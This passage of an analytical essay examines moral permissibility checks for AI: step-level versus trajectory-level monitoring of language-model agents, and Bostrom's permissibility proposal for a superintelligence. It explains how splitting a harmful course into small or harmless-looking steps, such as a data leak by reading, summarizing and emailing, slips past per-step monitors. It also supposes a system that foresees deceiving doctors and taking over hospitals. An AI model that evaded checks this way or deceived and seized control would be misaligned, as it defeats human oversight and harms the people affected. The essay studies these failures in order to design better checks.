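where *O*(δ) stands for a difference that shrinks at least in proportion to δ. An action that lasts for δ seconds can earn reward for only δ seconds, and it can push the world only a short distance from where it would otherwise have been. As δ approaches zero, every action therefore has the same value as following the policy, and the values no longer show which action is better. Tallec and colleagues credit the informal version of this argument to a 1994 paper by Leemon Baird.

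The same arithmetic applies to any check that allows a small loss per act. Suppose a bad behavior loses 1 unit of value per second compared with the best available behavior, and the check passes any act that loses no more than 0.05 units.

| Length of each act | Loss per act | Verdict on each act | Acts per second | Total loss per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | Fails | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.1 | Fails | 10 | 1 |
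| 0.01 seconds | 0.01 | Passes | 100 | 1 |

The behavior is the same in every row. With acts of 0.01 seconds, the check passes all 100 of them, although together they lose 1 unit. If the behavior loses *c* units per second and the tolerance is τ, an act of δ seconds passes whenever *c*δ ≤ τ. The check therefore permits losses of up to τ/δ per second, which is 5 units when acts last 0.01 seconds. Shortening the acts without changing the tolerance makes the check more lenient.

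A check with no tolerance would fail every one of these acts, but only if it could measure their values exactly. If its estimates are off by more than 0.01, it can't reliably distinguish the bad act from the best one. Tallec and colleagues found this problem in practice, when the performance of standard learning methods collapsed at short intervals. They solved it by dividing the difference in value by δ, which gives a quantity that still ranks actions as the interval shrinks:

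*A*(*s*, *a*) = (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)) / δ.

We can correct the tolerance in the same way, by setting it per second. A limit of 0.05 units per second allows an act of 0.01 seconds to lose only 0.0005 units, so the bad behavior fails the check however finely we divide it. But this doesn't limit the total loss, since behavior that loses 0.04 units per second would pass all day and lose 3,456 units. To prevent that, the check has to keep a running total or assess the whole course of action. If it assesses only the whole course, it can miss a serious loss in the morning that is offset by a gain in the afternoon.

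### Checking steps and checking trajectories

Tallec's theorem assumes that brief acts have small effects, but an AI agent can do great harm in a moment by sending one email. Yet researchers who test language-model agents have found that checking one step at a time misses a great deal. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes a shift from judging single responses to judging whole trajectories, the full sequence of an agent's actions and their results. The reason, according to Li, Luo and colleagues in *ATBench* (2026), is that risks often emerge gradually over many steps. *PASTABench* (2026) treats safety as a property of the trajectory that evaluators must assess continuously.

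*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies how steps that can each look safe may together amount to a violation. In its main example, an agent leaks data by reading a confidential file, writing a summary and emailing it outside the company. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran a language model on 40 simulated office tasks and recorded 357 trajectories. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone, then estimates the chance of a violation within the next few steps.

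| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe trajectories wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model shown the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Monitor tracking the accumulated state | 94.7% | 11.8% |

These figures come from only 72 test trajectories, and the comparison favors the new monitor because it classifies actions by largely the same rules that Dhodapkar and Pishori used to label the violations. Those rules don't cover the text of an email, so they can't show whether the agent removed the confidential parts, and a language model that judged such an email safe may sometimes have been right. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though a judge with no memory would plausibly miss leaks of this kind.

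A step-by-step check misses the data leak and the 0.01-second acts for different reasons. The final email does all the harm of the leak, so a check that kept a record of what the agent had read could condemn that single act by its outcome. Each 0.01-second act loses very little, so catching these acts requires adding up their losses.

Judging single steps can still be informative if the evaluator supplies the history. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) cut off recorded trajectories at points where safety was at stake and asked 20 models what they would do next. The leading models chose an unsafe action 5–7% of the time when there was a safe way to fulfil the user's request, and 27–40% of the time when there was none. In the second kind of case, a safe agent has to leave the request unfulfilled, so a list of only the ways to complete the task would omit every safe act.

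## Which acts a superintelligence's permissibility check should cover

A missing option can distort a test of today's agents. It could do much more damage if designers instructed a superintelligence (a system more capable than humans in virtually every domain) to do only what is morally permissible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers such an instruction in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014).

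### Bostrom's proposal

Bostrom asks which final goal designers should give a superintelligence. No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and people in every earlier period held moral beliefs that now look seriously mistaken. Building in today's convictions could make our mistakes permanent. Bostrom therefore considers indirect goals, which leave the system to work out what they require.

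One goal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what humanity would collectively want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Bostrom worries that even these idealized wishes could be morally odious. Another goal is to do what is morally right, which avoids that danger but may require something people would never choose, however well informed they were.

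The permissibility proposal combines the two. Among the acts that are morally permissible for it, the system should "take one that humanity's CEV would prefer". It should shut down in a controlled way if part of this instruction has no clear meaning, if we are radically confused about its meaning, if there are no objective moral truths, or if its creators acted impermissibly in building it. Bostrom specifies that the last condition concerns objective permissibility, because the system would presumably know relevant facts that its creators didn't.

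How much room this leaves for people's wishes depends on which moral theory is true. Many acts pass if morality consists of a few basic constraints, but few or none besides the best pass if it requires the best outcome. Bostrom's example is hedonistic consequentialism, on which an act is permissible only if no feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The system might then turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. We would probably all die, because human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

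Bostrom would rather set aside the Milky Way for us and let the system convert the other hundred billion galaxies. He admits that anyone who prefers this doesn't give permissibility absolute priority, but he thinks the preference is consistent with placing great weight on morality. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees. He argues that this plan differs from full conversion only in the Milky Way, where keeping the preserve might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares pointing to the other galaxies to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström shares the preference for the preserve and objects only to Bostrom's description of it. He still called the compromise "astonishing" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

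A participant in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), an online discussion of the chapter, found Häggström's view shocking and replied that we may still be uncertain about morality, and that in an infinite universe a finite loss may not matter. These are reasons to want a preserve in practice, but they don't answer Häggström, because in Bostrom's example the theory is true and the system knows it.

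*Position* (2026) uses a similar two-part structure but fixes the content of the moral part in advance. It proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even humanity's idealized wishes can't override, and deference to pluralism above it. Bostrom instead leaves the content to whatever moral theory is true, so his filter could turn out to be maximizing.

Bostrom doesn't specify how detailed the system's acts are when it applies the filter. He comes closest in a note to the previous chapter, on systems that learn their values. There he asks whether an action is a basic motor command or something larger, such as keeping a camera centered on a face. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, had already warned that consequentialism has numerous "free variables" that cause trouble for machine ethics. The set of acts to compare is plausibly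 another. The verdicts on the four sets below are inferences from the philosophical results, not Bostrom's own claims.

### Four sets of acts

Suppose that a maximizing form of consequentialism is true and that the system has four complete plans for dealing with a disease:

- cure it and make treatment compulsory (value 100);
- cure it and let people choose whether to be treated (99);
- cure it by experimenting on people without their consent (40);
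- do nothing (10).

The values include everything that matters morally, including the good of letting people choose. Humanity's idealized wishes favor voluntary treatment.

| Acts the check compares | Compulsory (100) | Voluntary (99) | Experiments (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete plans | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| "Cure the disease" and "don't cure it" | No separate verdict | No separate verdict | No separate verdict |
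| The proposed plan and not doing it | Passes | Depends on what the system would do otherwise | Depends on what the system would do otherwise |
| Every act and its omission | Passes | Fails | Fails |

If the check covers **complete plans**, only compulsory treatment passes. Voluntary treatment is wrong because it falls short by 1, so people's wishes can't affect which treatment is chosen. Bostrom himself makes this point about maximizing theories in general. Listing equally good versions of the cure, like listing Ada's fonts, would let people's wishes affect only trivial details.

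Some AI researchers already judge whole plans. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) count a plan as permissible on utilitarian grounds if and only if its final state is at least as good as every other state the system could reach. They point out that checking each action separately would forbid a step that temporarily lowers utility, even if the best final state depended on it. In their version of the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Diverting it leads to a state with utility 4 and doing nothing leads to one with utility −4, so only diverting it is permissible. Their rule depends only on the final state, so a modeler who cares about harm along the way has to include a record of that harm in the final state.

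**Broad descriptions.** "Cure the disease" easily passes the check. The best way of curing it has a value of 100, and even if the system would in fact cure it by running the experiments, the value would be 40, compared with 10 for doing nothing. The system could then go ahead with the experiments. Maximalists agree that the system may cure the disease, but they don't infer that it may do so by any method.

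Bostrom added the moral filter because people's idealized wishes might be odious, and a broad check would not stop such wishes. Once the system had permission to cure the disease, those wishes would determine how. This seems to give people the choice that Bostrom wanted them to have, since their wishes could select voluntary treatment. But if they favored the experiments, the system would carry those out. The broad check would also allow the Milky Way preserve. If converting the whole universe into hedonium is permissible, so is converting at least 99% of it. Although keeping one galaxy is still wrong, it is a version of that permissible act.

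If we want voluntary treatment to pass the check, it would be more honest to relax the moral standard, for example by allowing any plan within 1% of the best. The experiments would still fail. But if maximizing consequentialism is true, the relaxed standard would allow the system to act wrongly. Bostrom makes the same concession for the Milky Way.

**The proposed plan against not doing it.** Suppose the system proposes the experiments. If it would otherwise do nothing, the experiments pass (40 against 10). If it would otherwise offer voluntary treatment, they fail (40 against 99). This check permits more when the system's second choice is worse, which is the same flaw as in the example of the grandfather with the arsenic. If the system would otherwise release a pathogen, with a value of −50, even a plan worth −20 would pass.

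A fixed baseline removes part of this problem. To test whether a plan causes harm, Lindner and colleagues replace some of its actions with empty ones, let the rest of the plan run as far as it can, and check whether the harm still occurs. Worse plans the system could have chosen don't affect the result. If we borrow only the baseline and compare each plan with doing nothing, the plan worth −20 fails, but the experiments still pass because 40 is more than 10. The full test would reject the experiments, since the harm disappears if the system leaves them out. But it would also forbid diverting the trolley, so it isn't a test of maximizing consequentialism.

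The check could **compare every act with its omission**. Gustafsson proved that, under the binary view, an agent avoids all wrongdoing if and only if it takes a best course, so this check is exactly as strict as the check on complete plans. For example, a system that offers voluntary treatment, with a value of 99, wrongly omits compulsory treatment, with a value of 100.

Reaching the same result this way takes far more comparisons. If any grouping of plans counts as an act, four plans give 7 pairs of an act and its omission, and thirty plans give 536,870,911. Most of these pairs are useless. Only "compulsory treatment or not" reliably rules out voluntary treatment. A pair such as "compulsory treatment or experiments, or neither" can fail to rule it out, because the system might choose the experiments if it did one of the two. A designer who tests only a sample of pairs can therefore let a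 wrong plan through. Testing only the pair for each complete plan amounts to comparing complete plans.

### Who writes the list

The systems that machine ethicists have built so far usually consider a short list of acts. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes programs that judge or select from a set of possible actions for a given scenario. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) gives the example of a simulated care robot that compares six actions, such as charging itself or reminding a patient to take medication, on eight ethical features. Nobody could write out a superintelligence's options like this, so the system would have to generate them.

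In his note on value learning, Bostrom argues that estimating the value of an action takes further operations, and that if the system had to evaluate each of those as an action too, it could never get started. He concludes that some rough process must pick out a limited number of significant possibilities to evaluate.

The process therefore has more influence over which plans pass than it may seem to have. If it omits compulsory treatment, voluntary treatment is the best plan on the list and passes. If it lists only the experiments and doing nothing, the experiments pass. It can also list too much. If it included a plan worth 120 that the system couldn't carry out, every feasible plan would fail. These are inferences from the requirement that a permissible plan be at least as good as every alternative, and they apply however well the system estimates values.

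Some evidence suggests that today's models choose differently depending on who wrote the options. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 moral dilemmas with two options each and added a compromise and an option that reframed the conflict. People chose an added option at about the same rate whether other people had written it (60.4%) or GPT-5 had (62.2%). Fifteen language models chose an added option 41.0% of the time when people had written it and 82.0% when GPT-5 had. The two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap. Still, designers should probably be wary of letting one system both write the list of options and judge it.

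Even a system that could judge any plan perfectly would struggle to check them all. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) imagines an oracle that instantly gives the value of any plan. If the system can use each action at most once, four actions make 15 plans, or 64 if order matters. Ten actions make 1,023 and 9,864,100. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is a worst-case argument, and a superintelligence might sometimes prove that a plan is best without checking the others. When it can't, it knows only that the plan is the best it has found, which doesn't make the plan permissible under a maximizing theory.

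*Bounded Morality* (2026) suggests that moral rules can shrink the search, because a system can discard any plan that breaks a rule before comparing outcomes. This saves time but changes the moral theory, unless the rules discard only plans that were worse anyway.

If the list has no end and every plan on it has a better alternative, no plan passes the check. Bostrom considers this possibility for the goal of doing what is right. He suggests that the system could pick any act astronomically better than the best one a human would have chosen or, if no such act is feasible, one at least as good as the human's choice. Applied to the permissibility check, this rule would permit many plans, leaving a real choice to be made according to people's wishes. But a plan slightly worse than the best on a finite list would be wrong, and, strangely, adding an endless series of better plans could make it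 permissible.

An empty list of permissible plans is a practical problem too. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) points out that if a system may do only permissible acts and must never stop operating, it needs principles that always permit something. But Lindner and colleagues' version of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids both causing harm and failing to prevent it, permits nothing in the trolley problem. Maximizing consequentialism permits at least one plan if there are finitely many and their values stay fixed, but Gustafsson's banker shows that it may permit none if the values depend on what the agent does.

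The obvious fallback is for the system to shut down. One participant in Grace's discussion said that a rule against causing harm always allows doing nothing. Another, Vaniver, replied that inaction also leads to harm, and that our distinction between doing and allowing harm may not suit a system that affects so much at once. If maximizing consequentialism is true, Vaniver is right, and shutting down is wrong when the system could have cured the disease, because shutting down has a value of only 10. Designers who want to rely on shutdown therefore have to exempt it from the check.

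### Predicting its own misconduct

Suppose the system has found the cure and must decide today whether to leave doctors in charge of it or take over the hospitals. Taking over has a value of 40. If it leaves the doctors in charge, it could help them honestly, which has a value of 100. But it predicts that it would instead deceive them and misuse the cure, which has a value of 5.

An actualist who compares only the two immediate steps concludes that the system may take over (40 against 5). On this view, the system's own future dishonesty excuses its seizing power now. This is an inference from the philosophers' cases, and it has the same structure as the case of the murderer who is supposed to kill one person today because he would otherwise kill ten tomorrow.

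Checking complete plans blocks the excuse if the system can settle today that it will be honest, because its options then include leaving the doctors in charge and helping them. If nothing it can do today would ensure its honesty, that plan is not an option, and the check permits it to take over. A possibilist would still count the honest plan as an option. The system would then leave the doctors in charge, as it should, but would go on to deceive them.

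A person may have no good way out of this, but designers can treat a prediction of serious misconduct as a fault and require the system to report it and shut down. Bostrom's conditions for shutdown don't include such a prediction. If the prediction is correct and nobody can repair the system, the rule leads to a worse outcome, since shutting down has a value of 10 and taking over has a value of 40.

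The rule seems worth adopting despite this drawback. Designers would have trouble telling an honest prediction from a convenient one, and a system that could justify an act by saying it would otherwise do something worse would gain permissions by having bad dispositions. The rule should apply only to predictions about the system's own conduct. If the system predicts that thieves will steal the cure, it should take that into account.

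### Which set to use

The check that makes the final decision about what the system may do should cover complete plans, each specifying everything the system can now settle. Where a plan's outcome is uncertain, the check should use the probabilities of the possible outcomes. This rules out the experiments regardless of what the system would otherwise have done. It also gives the same answer as checking every omission, but takes much less work.

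The other sets still have uses. It is sensible to use broad descriptions when asking people what they want, as long as everyone understands that permission to cure the disease means only that some way of curing it is permissible. Comparing a proposed act with doing nothing could work as a quick veto when there isn't time to examine the alternatives, though an act that passes may still be wrong. A list of wrongful omissions could help explain afterwards what the system should have done.

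The argument against checking complete plans is that a maximizing check would then be most dangerous when it worked perfectly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that if designers give an AI a goal defined by outcomes, they can avoid catastrophe only by limiting its capabilities, because the space of strategies is vast and a capable system may find extreme ones. That argument is about badly specified goals, but in Bostrom's example the goal is morally correct and we die anyway. A cruder list of alternatives might save us by leaving out the hedonium plan, but only until the system thought of it.

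*Absolutist AI* (2023) defends absolute prohibitions instead. Suppose the resources that keep a hundred humans happy could make a million artificial beings ten times happier. A few engineers would still have no right to build technology that destroys people's lives and communities for the sake of those beings. We don't let elected officials maximize expected value without constraints, and we may have similar reasons not to let an AI do so.

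Prohibitions also avoid much of the problem of alternatives. Whether a plan kills everyone doesn't depend on what else the system could have done, so designers can apply a prohibition on killing everyone without a complete list of options. *Absolutist AI* notes that designers still have to make sure a prohibition covers everything they want to forbid. They should also apply it to whole plans, so that the system can't split a forbidden act into harmless-looking steps. If compulsory treatment were prohibited, voluntary treatment would be the best plan left.

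But if maximizing consequentialism is true, voluntary treatment is still wrong, and the prohibition rules out the only permissible plan. A system that had to obey both the prohibition and Bostrom's instruction would have no allowed way to cure the disease. So designers who add a prohibition also have to decide whether it takes priority over doing what is permissible, possibly before anyone knows which moral theory is true.
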